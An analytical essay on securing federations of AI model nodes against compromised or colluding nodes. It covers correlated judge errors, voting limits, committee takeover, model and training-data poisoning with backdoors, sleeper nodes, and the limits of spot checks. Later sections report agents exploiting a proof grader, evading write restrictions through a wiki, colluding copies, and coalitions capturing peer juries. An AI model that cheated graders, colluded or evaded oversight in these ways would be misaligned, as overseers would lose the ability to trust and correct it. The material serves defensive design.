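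The similarity affects how nodes grade other nodes. Goel and colleagues found that models judging free-text answers without a reference solution gave higher scores to models similar to themselves, even after allowing for accuracy. One judge, Qwen2.5-72B, marked 71 percent of a smaller Qwen model's answers correct and 67 percent of Llama-3.1-70B's, although Llama was more accurate on a multiple-choice version of the test (51 versus 41 percent). A panel of evaluators can therefore approve a mistake that its members would have made themselves.

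In *Consensus is Not Verification*, Denisov-Blanch, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) asked five open-weight models yes-or-no questions about facts, common sense, expert knowledge and future events, 25 times each. They combined the answers in five ways, including majority voting and weighting by the models' stated confidence, but none was consistently better than a single answer. On predictions of future events, none of these methods did better than chance.

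In the yes-or-no format, models that get a question wrong necessarily give the same wrong answer. The tests were also small, with 35 to 100 questions each. Voting sometimes seemed to help, and one model's accuracy on factual questions rose from 74 to 80 percent, although the uncertainty was large. But Denisov-Blanch and colleagues also examined mathematics problems with many possible wrong answers. On 53 percent of the problems that several models got wrong, the models gave the same wrong answer.

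The researchers also gave models strings of random characters and told them to choose A, B, C or D. There was no right answer, yet some pairs of models agreed clearly more often than they would by chance. Shared facts cannot explain this, so some of the agreement must come from shared biases, such as a preference for certain letters.

When every node in a federation runs the same model, the honest nodes' answers resemble repeated samples from that model. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) analysed 265,000 such samples, which 53 people collected for a university course. They put each question to a model in OpenAI's GPT-4.1 family 50 times. The questions came from AIME, a mathematics competition, and GPQA Diamond, the set of graduate-level science questions that Fortytwo also used.

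Agreement among the 50 answers only weakly predicted whether the majority was right. The rank correlation, which is 0 for no relationship and 1 for a perfect one, ranged from 0.20 to 0.59. The largest model gave the most consistent answers. On GPQA, at least 80 percent of its answers matched in 77 percent of cases, and the majority was wrong in 48 percent of those cases. Some of the agreement came from the order of the options. When Ding shuffled them, the accuracy of a smaller model's majority answer fell from 50 to 29 percent in a test with 48 questions.

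Ding also compared GPT-4.1 with three Claude models from another company, Anthropic. GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 were both wrong on 14 questions and chose the same wrong option on ten of them, about twice as many as expected by chance. The result for Claude Opus 4.7, the most capable of the three, was weaker and not statistically significant. The samples are small, and some of the GPQA answer keys may be wrong.

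Newer models make fewer mistakes, but voting corrects few of those that remain. In *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (2026), taking the majority of five answers corrected only 18 of GPT-5's first answers to 1,037 questions from the reasoning test for admission to American law schools. In a smaller test in the same paper, the best models usually repeated their few errors in all five answers. Consistency may even be a warning sign. In *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* (2026), Mancoridis and Hitzig found that more self-consistent models were also more prone to mistakes.

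### The case for majority voting

Patel, Surendira and colleagues (2026) are much more optimistic in *The Six Sigma Agent*. They work at Lyzr, a company that sells AI agents. Their system splits a job into small steps with definite answers, gives each step to several cheap models, groups their answers by meaning and accepts the answer from the largest group. It starts with five answers and collects more, up to 13, if the vote is close.

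If each answer is wrong 5 percent of the time and the errors are independent, the chance that at least three of five are wrong is

10 × 0.05³ × 0.95² + 5 × 0.05⁴ × 0.95 + 0.05⁵ ≈ 0.0012

or about 0.12 percent. With 13 answers, a majority is wrong about once in a million steps. Patel and colleagues report 3.4 errors per million in business tasks such as processing invoices, compared with 50,000 for a single cheap model.

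They consider correlated errors too. If ρ is the correlation between two models' errors, p the error rate of a single model and P the error rate of the vote under independence, their formula limits the error rate of the vote to

(1 − ρ) × P + ρ × p

They report that ρ was 0.42 for repeated answers from one model, 0.18 after they varied the temperature, and about 0.08 with models from different families. The formula then gives the following results for 13 answers and p = 0.05:

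| Correlation between errors | Errors per million steps |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1 |
| 0.08 | 4,000 |
| 0.18 | 9,000 |
| 0.42 | 21,000 |

Even at the lowest measured correlation, there could be over a thousand times as many errors as the reported 3.4. With 13 answers, the correlation ρ would have to stay below about 0.00005. The paper states that the design tolerates correlations up to about 0.99, but an algebra mistake made that figure one minus the correct limit.

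The formula still supports a more modest case for voting, since 4,000 errors per million with different model families would be less than a tenth of a single cheap model's rate. Small steps with definite answers also suit voting better than graduate-level science questions, because more of the errors are likely to be random. But Patel and colleagues concede that voting cannot correct systematic errors. They also treat models as fallible rather than malicious, so their results do not apply to a federation with compromised nodes.

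### Diversity as a remedy

Running different models to reduce shared mistakes helps meet the quorum conditions only if it lowers e or u in tests on the federation's own tasks. He and Yu illustrate this with invented figures for seven nodes, one of them compromised. If all seven run the same model, with e = 5 and u = 2, a safe quorum needs seven votes, but a correct answer is guaranteed only four. With three model families, e falls to 2 and u to 1, so a quorum of five works.

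It is uncertain whether a real federation could achieve such a reduction. On Helm, Kim and colleagues found that, after allowing for accuracy, two models from the same company shared only about two percentage points more of their errors than models from different companies. Some apparently unrelated models made almost identical mistakes. For example, a Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.9 percent of the questions that both got wrong, although the researchers knew of no public connection between them. Using models from three vendors is therefore weak evidence that their errors are independent.

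Nodes that run different models can also rely on the same sources. If seven nodes look up a drug dose on the same outdated web page, they may all give the same wrong dose. Giving each node a different reference work might reduce this risk more than changing its model.

Diversity also has drawbacks. A less capable model may make different mistakes only because it makes more of them. Different models also word their answers differently and disagree more often about correct answers, which raises u. In the example with 13 nodes and f = 2, suppose diversity lowers e from eight to five. If u rises from one to three, only a quorum of eight works, and if u rises to four, no quorum size works.

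A coordinator can account for shared errors when it counts votes, rather than try to eliminate them. In work presented in 2026, Balasubramanian, Podkopaev and Kasiviswanathan model which AI judges tend to agree and weigh their votes accordingly. If two of three judges are near-copies of each other, their two votes against the third may be worth little more than one. This approach also depends on measurements from known cases, and a compromised node could behave differently once its vote matters.

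Measurements also go out of date. He and Yu suggest repeating them about every 30 days and whenever a node changes its model, search sources or tools. Companies that offer models only through an online service sometimes update them without notice. Two such services could start making the same mistake after an update, even though their names and prices stay the same.

### Joint takeover

When nodes share a mistake, the number of compromised nodes doesn't change. But an attacker who exploits one weakness that many nodes share can take them over together, raising that number far above f in minutes.

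In November 2025, the security company Oligo described such a weakness in several serving programs, including vLLM, SGLang and Nvidia's TensorRT-LLM. These programs accepted messages from other machines in a format that can carry executable commands. An attacker could run any code on the server, but only if the installation exposed the network connection that received these messages. Developers had copied the unsafe code from one project to another, so operators who deliberately chose different programs could still have the same flaw.

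The usual argument that f is small assumes that break-ins are independent. Suppose each of 100 nodes has a 2 percent chance of being broken into in a given year. If the break-ins are independent, the chance that attackers compromise at least 34 nodes, enough to defeat any quorum for the shared record, is about 3 in 10³². If they all result from one flaw in software that every node runs, the chance is 2 percent. The average number of compromised nodes is two in both cases, so it can't be used to measure this risk.

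In the running example, suppose that 50 of the 100 nodes run the same vulnerable program, including ten of the 20 that are already compromised. If the attacker who controls those 20 exploits the flaw, the number of compromised nodes rises to 60. The attacker then holds a majority on about 72 percent of seven-member committees, up from 2.8 percent. Enlarging the committees to 21 members would raise that figure to 85 percent.

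An attacker could also tamper with a popular open-weight model before operators download it, so that every copy gives a false answer to certain questions. Comparing a node with a trusted copy would not reveal this if the trusted copy came from the same source. The nodes would still follow the protocol, so the tampering would raise e rather than f. A flaw in the serving software is more dangerous if it also gives the attacker the node's signing key, because the node can then vote twice. The kind of trusted hardware that Fides uses would prevent the double vote but not the false answer.

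A cloud company that rents machines to many nodes can also be the common weakness, whichever model or serving program each node uses.

A federation can limit how many nodes depend on any one product. The shared record in the running example, with its quorum of 67, tolerates 33 compromised nodes. If 20 are already compromised, no single flaw may affect more than 13 of the other 80. Those 80 nodes would therefore need at least seven serving programs with no vulnerable code in common. The same limit would apply to operating systems, model files and cloud companies. Few federations could meet it, because a handful of products dominate each of these markets.

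Fast repairs help if the developers find a flaw before attackers use it. The coordinator can suspend the affected nodes until their operators install the fix, but suspending 50 of 100 nodes leaves too few to reach a quorum of 67, so nothing can be added to the shared record. The other 50 nodes, ten of them compromised, could safely continue with a quorum of 34. The federation would have to agree on this emergency rule in advance, because the remaining nodes would not have enough votes to adopt it after the suspension.

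## Coordinated and adaptive attackers

A flaw in shared software gives an attacker whichever nodes run it, but an attacker can also choose nodes deliberately. A static attacker fixes its nodes and their behaviour in advance, while an adaptive attacker chooses them after seeing the defence or the committee. Most of the percentages given so far assume a static attacker, and some do not hold at all against an adaptive one.

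### Attackers in order of strength

In the mildest case, there is no attacker and nodes fail independently. If 20 of the 100 nodes in the running example fail this way, they tend to return different wrong answers. Four of these seldom match, so a committee with a quorum of four almost never accepts a wrong answer, except on questions with only two or three possible answers.

A fixed coalition is more dangerous because its members agree on a lie beforehand. If the same 20 nodes collude, they control 2.8 percent of seven-member committees.

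The coalition may also know the quorum, the aggregator and the formula for trust scores. This knowledge helps it a great deal against trust scores and outlier filters, which work only while attackers behave differently from honest nodes, a limitation that sleeper nodes rely on. It does not help against a quorum, because the theorems already assume that compromised nodes do whatever causes the most damage.

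A stronger attacker waits until the coordinator has drawn the committee and then breaks into its members. An attacker may also abandon some nodes and take over others. It could control each node at some point during a year without ever holding more than f at once.

| Attacker | What still holds | What fails |
|---|---|---|
| Independent faults | All thresholds, usually with room to spare | Nothing |
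| Fixed coalition | Quorums, with at most f compromised nodes; the odds for random committees | Estimates that treat errors as independent |
| Coalition that knows the defence | The same quorums and odds | Trust scores and filters that look for unusual behaviour |
| Attacker that picks nodes after the draw | Quorums of the whole federation, if f covers every node the attacker can reach | The odds for random committees |
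| Attacker that moves between nodes | Quorums, if at most f nodes are compromised at a time and stolen keys stop working | Trust scores, because a newly captured node brings its good record with it |

### Takeovers after the draw

Suppose the attackers already hold X of the seven seats and can take over m more members before the committee answers. They control the result if X + m ≥ 4. If 20 nodes are compromised to begin with, the chances are:

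| Members the attackers can take over after the draw | Committees they control |
|---|---|
| 0 | 2.8% |
| 1 | 14.1% |
| 2 | 42.6% |
| 3 | 80.2% |
| 4 | 100% |

An attacker that starts with no nodes is certain to capture the committee after taking over four members. That is 4 percent of the federation, whereas the shared record tolerates 33 compromised nodes when all 100 vote on it. The number of takeovers needed grows only in proportion to committee size, so a committee of 21 takes 11. Bribing members works as well as breaking into their machines.

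An attacker can also silence honest members by flooding them with traffic. With a fixed quorum of four, this can delay an answer but cannot get a false one accepted. The risk is greater if the coordinator accepts the majority of whatever replies arrive in time. If two of the seven members are compromised and the attacker silences four of the five honest ones, the false answer wins by two votes to one.

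### Secret committees

To stop attackers from targeting a committee, a trusted coordinator can draw it after the query arrives, contact the members privately and publish their names only after accepting an answer. Compromised members still know they have seats, and they can compare prompts to work out how many of them are on the same committee. They can then protect their trust scores by lying only when they hold four seats. But they cannot tell which honest nodes hold the other seats unless they can watch the coordinator's network traffic.

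Without a trusted coordinator, the nodes can choose a committee by private lottery, as the blockchain Algorand does. Each node combines its secret key with a public random number to produce a ticket that nobody else can compute. If the ticket falls below a published limit, the node is on the committee. It sends its vote with a proof that the ticket is genuine, so outsiders learn that it is a member only after it has voted. Nodes must register their keys before anyone knows the random number, or an attacker could generate keys until it found winning ones.

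A lottery produces committees of varying size. If each of the 100 nodes has a 7 percent chance of winning, the average committee has seven members, but 7.4 percent of committees have fewer than four and cannot reach a quorum of four. The 20 compromised nodes win at least four seats 4.7 percent of the time, compared with 2.8 percent when the size is fixed at seven. Blockchains reduce this variation by drawing much larger committees. This is practical because their members only sign short messages, whereas each member of an AI committee runs a large model.

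### Short terms

Voting reveals which nodes are on a committee. If the same committee answers a whole conversation, attackers may identify its members during the first question and take them over before the second. The coordinator can prevent this by drawing a new committee for every question, but each new node then has to process the conversation from the beginning, and more nodes receive the user's text. In the running example, the chance that at least one compromised node has received part of the conversation is about 80 percent after one question and 96 percent after two questions to separate committees.

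To prevent targeted break-ins, a committee's term only has to be shorter than the time attackers need to take over a node. If breaking into a chosen node takes at least six hours, a committee that serves for one hour is safe. This protection fails if the attackers already have a way in or can bribe an operator within minutes.

Members should also delete the signing keys they used during their term so that an attacker who breaks in later cannot backdate a contradictory vote.

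### Periodic recovery

A federation can limit an attacker that moves between nodes by restoring every node on a schedule, even those no one suspects. The operator wipes the machine, reinstalls the software and the model from a trusted copy, and replaces the keys. Castro and Liskov later added this kind of recovery to PBFT. With scheduled recovery, the fault bound applies to a limited period instead of the whole life of the system.

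If attackers take over r nodes a day and every node goes through recovery every D days, they hold at most r × D nodes at once. The shared record stays safe as long as

r × D ≤ f

With f = 33 and one takeover a day, attackers exceed the bound on day 34 if nobody restores the nodes. If every node is restored once every 14 days, attackers never hold more than 14 nodes. At three takeovers a day they could hold 42, so the federation would have to shorten the cycle to 11 days.

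Large models make recovery slower. A model with a trillion 8-bit parameters takes up about a terabyte, which needs more than two hours to download at one gigabit per second. But if each of the 100 nodes is offline for three hours every 14 days, on average fewer than one is offline at any given time.

Recovery removes an intruder but not the flaw that let it in. An attacker with a working method can return within minutes, and r × D is then a poor indicator of the number of compromised nodes. Recovery also does not help if the operator is the attacker, because a dishonest operator can report a recovery that never took place.

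### How attackers defeated robust training

Researchers have tested adaptive attackers for longer in federated training than in serving. In training, each participant sends the server an update, which is a long list of numbers, and the server combines the updates. Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017) proved in *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning* that no linear combination of the updates, such as an average, tolerates even one compromised participant.

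Krum is a rule that selects a single update. It adds up the squared distances from each update to its nearest neighbours and picks the update with the smallest total, so an update far from all the others cannot be selected. Krum came with a proof that training still converges under certain conditions, and researchers soon proved similar guarantees for the trimmed mean and the median. A later rule, Bulyan, combined Krum with trimming.

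*A Little Is Enough* (Baruch, Baruch and Goldberg, 2019) showed that an attacker can do serious harm with small changes, contrary to the assumption behind these defences. Its attack changed many numbers slightly, keeping them all within the range that honest participants normally produce, and got past every defence of the time. With 20 percent of participants compromised, the attack cut the accuracy of a CIFAR-10 image classifier by 50 percent. It could also plant a backdoor, which makes the model give the attacker's chosen answer to certain inputs, without lowering accuracy on the rest.

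The attackers could estimate the normal range from their own data, without seeing the honest participants'. The same false updates worked against Krum, the trimmed mean and Bulyan, so the attackers did not need to know which defence the server used.

In *Local Model Poisoning Attacks to Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning* (2019), Fang, Cao and colleagues designed false updates to defeat specific aggregation rules. Their attack on Krum raised the error rate of a handwritten-digit classifier from 11 to 75 percent. Attacks designed for one rule also worked, to varying degrees, against others. Fang and colleagues then tried two defenses in which the server tests updates on its own validation data and rejects harmful ones. The better defense stopped the attack designed for the trimmed mean but not the one designed for Krum.

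Neither attack disproved the theorems. As Fang and colleagues explain, the guarantees describe how the error shrinks as data grows, ignoring constant factors. Bounds of 1/√n and 100/√n therefore count as equally good, although the difference can determine whether a model is usable.

Later work calculated some of these constants. *Fixing by Mixing* (2023) proves that a slightly modified Krum meets the definition of robust averaging given earlier, with

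κ = 6 × (1 + f/(n − 2f))

With 100 participants and f = 20, κ is 8, so the selected update can differ from the honest participants' mean by up to √8, or about 2.8, times their typical spread. With f = 49, the permitted distance grows to about 12 times the spread. Baruch and colleagues found that shifting each number by one standard deviation was sometimes enough to take control of training, so an attack can succeed without violating the guarantee.

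Training is especially vulnerable because small shifts in the same direction add up over many rounds. In serving, queries are usually independent, so the shifts do not accumulate. But a small shift can still change the answer when the vote is close, as the attacks on federated inference showed.

### Defences that rely on trusted data

Attackers still defeat rules based only on the distances between updates. *Bypassing Krum* (2026) describes an attack that gets past Krum by optimising false updates for its selection rule. Some newer defences therefore give the server trusted information. *FedGreed* (2025), for example, assumes that the server holds a trusted approximation of the loss, the measure of error that training is meant to reduce.

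Molodtsov, Medyakov and colleagues (2026), in *Bant*, go further and claim to tolerate a compromised majority. Their server keeps a small trusted dataset, the trial data. In each round it measures how much each update alone would lower the loss on this data, and counts an update that raises the loss as zero. It then adjusts each participant's weight:

new weight = (1 − β) × old weight + β × own improvement / total improvement

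Here β, between 0 and 1, sets how quickly the weights change. Suppose three participants start with equal weights and β is 0.5. The first update lowers the loss by 0.03, the second lowers it by 0.01 and the third raises it. Their new weights are 0.54, 0.29 and 0.17. The third participant still has some weight from earlier rounds, so the server also leaves out any update that raises the trial loss in the current round.

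An earlier version, *Trial and Trust* (Molodtsov, Medyakov and colleagues, 2025), reports tests with heart recordings from five hospitals. The trial data consisted of only 100 recordings from a public collection. The table gives F1 scores for detecting atrial fibrillation, a heart rhythm disorder. An F1 score accounts for both missed cases and false alarms, and a perfect score is 1.

| Method | No attack | 2 of 5 hospitals imitate normal variation | 3 of 5 send updates trained on wrong labels | 4 of 5 send the honest average reversed |
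|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 0.81 | 0.12 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| FLTrust, which also uses trusted data | 0.80 | 0.12 | 0.75 | 0.13 |
| Centered Clip with mixing, which uses none | 0.81 | 0.59 | 0.72 | 0.12 |
| BANT | 0.83 | 0.77 | 0.78 | 0.68 |

Baruch and colleagues introduced an attack that imitates normal variation, and BANT withstood it well. FLTrust had trusted data, like BANT, but failed against this attack, so how a server uses such data matters. AutoBANT, a variant of BANT, scored only 0.28 when three hospitals used wrong labels.

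The claim about a compromised majority requires an honest server whose trial data resemble the participants' data, and at least one honest participant in every round. The compromised participants may change from round to round, and the server does not need to know how many there are. However, training is slower when fewer participants are honest. In BANT's theorem, one term of the error bound grows with n/G, where n is the number of participants and G is the number of honest ones, so the term is five times as large when only one of five hospitals is honest as when all five are.

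The five attacks in these experiments came from the earlier literature and did not target the trial data. An update would gain weight if it improved the model on the trial data while planting a backdoor for inputs the data does not include. BANT therefore protects average accuracy better than it protects accuracy on the rare inputs an attacker targets.

BANT is consistent with the limits on voting because it uses trial data as an outside check. In training, one small dataset can test every update, but the same method would be harder to use in serving because each user asks a new question. If the coordinator already had a trusted way to check each answer, it would hardly need a vote.

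### Can language models run the vote themselves?

In some designs, the models exchange messages, try to persuade each other and decide when they have agreed, rather than sending answers to a program that counts them. Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer (2026) tested this with a simple task in *Can AI Agents Agree?* Each agent, a program driven by a language model, starts with a random number between 0 and 50. In every round, the agents see each other's proposals and reasons, make a new proposal and vote on whether to stop. The game ends when two-thirds vote to stop, or after 50 rounds. The agents succeed if all the honest ones hold the same number and at least one of them started with it.

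Only 41.6 percent of 600 runs without attackers reached valid agreement. The larger of the two models, Qwen3-14B, succeeded in 67.4 percent of its runs and the smaller, Qwen3-8B, in 15.8 percent. Success fell from 46.6 percent in groups of four to 33.3 percent in groups of 16. Warning the agents about possible attackers lowered the larger model's success rate from 75.4 to 59.1 percent and doubled the time it took to agree.

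The task requires no judgement. Every agent receives every proposal, so a group without attackers would agree after one exchange if each agent ran a program that adopts the lowest number from the first round.

Berdoz and colleagues then added one to four attackers to eight honest agents running the larger model. Even one attacker sharply reduced the success rate. Most failed runs timed out, and the honest agents seldom settled on an invalid number, so the attackers damaged liveness far more than safety. With one attacker, six of the nine agents had to vote to stop, so the honest agents could have ended the run without the attacker's vote. With four attackers, all eight honest agents had to vote to stop in the same round.

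These attackers were weak because they could not equivocate, forge identities or block messages, and they all followed a single strategy. The agents ran on small models from one family, and each setting with attackers had only 25 runs. Much more capable models would probably agree on a number more often. The results are therefore poor evidence about the best current models, but they show that a language model does not automatically follow a protocol just because its prompt describes one.

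*Resilient Consensus in Agentic AI* (Anand and Pappas, 2026) compared a similar game with the classical limit, N ≥ 3B + 1, where N is the total number of agents and B is the number of attackers. The game used 15 honest agents running Llama 3.2 3B, an even smaller model. In theory, suitable rules can bring these agents to agreement despite up to seven attackers. In one test, at the standard temperature setting, the agents agreed in seven of ten runs without attackers, one of ten with two attackers and three of ten with four. Allowing more rounds did not reliably help.

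In the main experiment, agreement rose to about 100 percent when a few lines of ordinary code filtered the proposals before each honest agent saw them. The code sorted the proposals and removed the B highest and B lowest, and the model then chose its next number after reading the rest. The filter also worked without being set to the exact number of attackers. When it always removed six values from each end, the agents agreed in every run with zero, two or four attackers.

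The filter even worked with more attackers than the classical limit allows. This does not contradict the theorem, which implies only that some attack must succeed beyond the limit. The attackers in the experiment did not know that the filter existed and pushed their numbers towards the extremes, which the filter removes. Anand and Pappas expect that an attacker could evade it by proposing numbers within the range of the honest nodes' numbers. Baruch and colleagues had already exploited the same weakness in robust training.

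### Ordinary code should run the protocol

The two experiments support having models answer questions and, where necessary, judge answers, while ordinary code draws the committee, checks signatures, counts votes, enforces deadlines and decides when a quorum exists. The theorems apply to nodes that follow fixed rules, so a model that sometimes misreads the rules counts as faulty even if its operator is honest. If four of 13 nodes are compromised, the group cannot tolerate a fifth that miscounts.

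Models may recognise suspicious explanations or new kinds of attack that code cannot, but they can report these to the program without having the power to change the quorum. Better models might make almost no procedural mistakes, but the evidence for their reliability would still be only a good test record, whereas a short program can be proved correct. An attacker could also try to persuade a model with text. Code has faults too, as the flaws in published protocols showed, but engineers can inspect it and repair every copy in the same way.

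### Honest agents that start to cheat

A fault bound treats each node as either honest or compromised. Experiments with large groups of agents show that honest nodes can become dishonest without anyone breaking into them. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 472*, describes a Google DeepMind study from September 2026, *A Case Study on Emergent Cheating and Whistleblowing in Autonomous Research Swarms*. The researchers gave 100 agents running Gemini 3.1 Pro 71 mathematical conjectures to prove in Lean and told them not to cheat. The agents could post on a public board, send private messages and read a shared library of accepted proofs.

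In the first 57 minutes, the agents solved 37 problems properly. Then one agent found a flaw in the automatic grader. Its false proofs passed and went into the library, where others learned the method, and within 27 minutes the group had "solved" the other 34. Nine percent of the agents used the flaw readily, and another 5 percent hesitated or refused at first but joined in later. Some concluded that the threat of punishment was a bluff. Honest work also stopped being rewarded, because each problem closed as soon as someone submitted an accepted proof.

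Another 24 percent of the agents refused to cheat and tried to stop it by warning others, filing reports or boycotting the task. Their reports went to an address nobody monitored, and they could not remove a false proof or penalise its author. The remaining 62 percent never noticed the cheating. According to The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway*, the behaviour recurred in independent runs.

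For a federation, the spread of cheating matters more than the original exploit. The number of cheating agents rose from nine to 14 because cheating went unpunished. An outside check can also fail for all agents at once, as when the grader accepted each false proof without a vote.

Copies of one model may coordinate without being recruited. In *More than Independent* (2026), copies take the same quiz, each with notes that contain only some of the answers, and can collude by sharing answers. Averaged over five models, the collusion rate rose from 17 percent with two copies to 56 percent with 128. The behaviour of pairs closely predicted the rate in groups of up to 16, but in the largest groups most models colluded more than predicted, because each copy responded to what many others had already written. Groups that mixed two models colluded less than the average of the corresponding single-model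 groups. This is a reason to mix models in a federation even if they make the same mistakes.

Cutting the connections between agents is difficult. Clark reports that OpenAI's agents, which were supposed to read the internet but not write to it, left about 18,000 posts on an obscure German wiki, which they used to exchange answers and ways around their restrictions.

### Who should judge the cheats

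A second Google DeepMind study, *AI Agents Can Self-Govern*, gave agents the powers that the September objectors lacked. According to EconoTimes' *AI Agents Caught Every Fraudulent Proof Until Coalitions Captured Peer Juries* (2026), the study appeared on 4 December 2026 and covers more than 200 simulations under 37 conditions. A hundred agents, most of them running Gemini 4 models, again worked on 71 conjectures in Lean. Without the new powers, 44 to 50 percent of all proofs were fraudulent.

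With them, the agents retracted every fraudulent proof, expelled every offender, and punished no honest agent, although nobody had specifically told them to monitor each other. But a dishonest coalition that made up about half of the group could take control of the peer juries that decide on sanctions and use them to expel honest agents.

A coalition with nearly half of the agents is dangerous because each jury it controls makes the next one easier to control. Suppose a jury consists of seven agents drawn at random, and every agent votes with its own side. A coalition of 50 among 100 agents has a majority on half of the juries. If it expels ten honest agents without losing any of its own, it controls 62 percent of later juries, and after 25 expulsions it controls 84 percent. A coalition of 20 starts with only 2.8 percent of the juries, so expulsions tend to shrink it instead.

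EconoTimes reports that independent juries and designated "police" juries resisted capture better than peer juries, though it gives no rates for each design. A coalition that grows among the agents does not automatically gain seats on a jury whose members come from elsewhere. This protection depends on who appoints the members. A permanent police force also gives an adaptive attacker a short, stable list of targets, unlike a secret jury drawn for each case.

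Giving one organisation the power to judge is safe only while that organisation is honest. *Guardrails Between Agents* (2026) tested a central host that enforced rules among agents from several organisations. When the host's own organisation cheated, the host let through 71 of that organisation's crimes, upheld none of the 42 complaints against its agents, and upheld all 55 of the organisation's false reports against innocent agents. The experiment used one model and one dominant offender, and the agents had no way to attack the protocol itself.

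A federation can avoid depending on a single judge by having a secret, randomly drawn jury examine each accusation. It can also record the evidence where every operator can check it, and remove a node only if that node fails an outside check. A jury controlled by attackers could still acquit a guilty node, but could not expel an honest one by votes alone.

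## What damage can be bounded and at what cost

Expelling a compromised node stops its lies but does not undo the ones users have already acted on. How much damage a federation can rule out depends on which kind of damage its designer has in mind:

- the chance that a given answer is wrong
- the number of wrong answers over time
- the loss from the single worst wrong answer
- harm that never passes through a vote, such as a leaked prompt

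A quorum limits the chance that one answer is wrong. In the running example, four matching votes out of seven keep it at 2.8 percent, as long as the coordinator draws committees at random and honest nodes answer correctly. The number of wrong answers still grows without limit as queries increase, from 28,000 in a million queries to 280,000 in ten million. Trust scores can cap that number, but only if the coordinator finds out which answers were right. Neither method limits the loss from one wrong answer, and a quorum makes leaks more likely.

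### A cap on the number of mistakes

*The Weighted Majority Algorithm* (Littlestone and Warmuth, 1992) gives the best-known bound on damage. Every node starts with a weight of 1. For each yes-or-no question, the coordinator asks all N nodes and returns the answer whose supporters have more total weight. It then learns the right answer and halves the weight of every node that was wrong.

Charikar (2013), in *Learning from Experts*, gives a short proof. The total weight starts at N. Whenever the coordinator is wrong, at least half of the weight was behind the wrong answer, so halving it removes at least a quarter of the total. After M mistakes, the total is at most N × (3/4)ᴹ. The best node, which has made m mistakes, still has a weight of (1/2)ᵐ, and this cannot exceed the total:

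(1/2)ᵐ ≤ N × (3/4)ᴹ

Taking logarithms gives

M ≤ 2.41 × (m + log₂ N)

If one of 100 nodes never errs, the coordinator makes at most 16 mistakes, however many questions it answers and even if the other 99 nodes are compromised. If 20 nodes never err and the other 80 collude, the maximum is five by the same argument, because the 20 keep a combined weight of 20.

This is consistent with the limits on voting because the coordinator learns the truth after every round, which gives it a perfect outside check. Without that check, as Charikar points out, a plain majority can be wrong every time even when one expert is never wrong.

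A federation rarely learns whether every answer was correct. If it checks a random 1% of answers, the cap of 16 mistakes applies only to those, and the expected total can be as high as 1,600. The algorithm also requires every node to answer every question, which takes 100 times as much computation as asking one node.

The cap is also much weaker if even the best node makes mistakes. If that node is wrong on 1 percent of a million questions, the cap is about 24,000 mistakes, hardly better than the random committees. Charikar describes a randomised version in which the coordinator follows a single node, chosen with probability proportional to its weight, and multiplies the weight of each mistaken node by 3/4 instead of 1/2. The expected number of mistakes is then at most 1.15m + 4 ln N, or about 11,500 here, provided the attackers cannot predict the choice.

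Expelling every node at its first mistake would lower the cap for 100 nodes from 16 to six. But this works only if at least one node never errs, because otherwise the coordinator may eventually expel them all.

An attacker who adapts can still gain something. *Malicious Experts versus the multiplicative weights algorithm in online prediction* (Bayraktar, Poor and Zhang, 2020) studies a forecaster with two experts. One is honest and right with probability μ, while the other knows the truth and tries to maximize the forecaster's loss. The forecaster takes a weighted average of their predictions, and its loss is the distance between that average and the truth.

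If the malicious expert has to plan its lies in advance, the average loss in the long run is 1 − μ, the same as following the honest expert alone. If it can react to events, the loss is higher, but never above 1 − μ². For example, it can lie when it holds half of the weight, then tell the truth until the honest expert makes a mistake and its share returns to half. With μ = 0.9 and a rule that halves an expert's weight after each mistake, this raises the loss from 10 to 11.5 percent, and the upper limit is 19 percent. Bayraktar and colleagues also prove that an adaptive version of the algorithm is optimal in the long run.

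### Lies saved for the costliest queries

The cap limits the number of mistakes but not the harm each one does. Sixteen wrong restaurant tips do little harm, but 16 false payment instructions could ruin a company. A sleeper node can reserve its false answers for the queries that matter most.

One reply is to use larger quorums when more money is at stake. Suppose an answer authorises a payment of $1 million, and the attackers will steal it if they control the committee. With seven members, the expected loss is about $28,000. With 21 members and a simple majority, it falls to about $150. If all 100 nodes vote and the coordinator requires 51 matching votes, the 20 compromised nodes cannot authorise the payment.

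A larger quorum makes the loss less likely but no smaller. If the honest nodes share a mistake on 1 percent of such queries, the expected loss stays at $10,000 or more, no matter how many of them vote. The coordinator also often cannot tell which queries are costly, since a question about a supplier's bank details may look routine.

Delaying an action gives others time to object. A bank can hold a payment for a day, and one honest node that proves the answer false can stop the payment. But the delay only helps if someone checks the action before it goes through. If the federation checks 5 percent of held payments, 95 percent of the false ones still go through, so it has to check every high-stakes action. Delay is also useless if the harm is immediate, as when a doctor needs a dose within minutes.

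A limit on what one answer can do is more dependable. If no answer can move more than $1,000, 16 mistakes cost at most $16,000. Such limits matter most for agents that can make payments or run commands. *The Proxy Knows Too Much* (2026) points out that a coding agent runs commands and installs software with the developer's own authority, so a tampered tool call has that authority too. The user can reduce the worst possible loss by giving the agent fewer permissions, even without knowing how many nodes are compromised.

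### Spot checks and expulsion

A federation can also cap the number of lies by checking a random sample of answers. Suppose the coordinator re-runs each answer with probability p on a machine it trusts, recognises every false answer it re-runs, and expels the node at once. The first k lies all escape with probability (1 − p)ᵏ. Adding these probabilities for every k gives the average number of undetected lies:

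(1 − p) + (1 − p)² + (1 − p)³ + … = (1 − p) / p

With p = 5 percent, a node tells an average of 19 lies before the coordinator detects one. If the coordinator checks answers only after delivering them, the detected lie also reaches a user, which raises the average to 20. About one node in 20 tells 58 or more lies before detection.

Lying less often does not raise a node's average number of undetected lies. The node in the payroll example, which alters one answer in 10,000, also averages 19 undetected lies, over about 200,000 answers. A trust score would hardly have reacted to such a node, but expulsion removes it at the first detected lie.

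Every identity gets its own allowance, and so does every return under a new name. If an attacker has k identities and each rejoins r times, the average total is

k × (r + 1) × (1 − p) / p

The 20 compromised nodes in the running example can tell 380 undetected lies if they never rejoin and 1,900 if each rejoins four times. If rejoining is free, the total has no limit.

Because false alarms also expel honest nodes, immediate expulsion suits exact re-runs better than statistical tests.

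Nodes must not be able to predict which answers the coordinator will check. The design in *VeriLLM* (2025) selects the sample only after the nodes have committed to their results, and nodes cannot distinguish a check from a live query.

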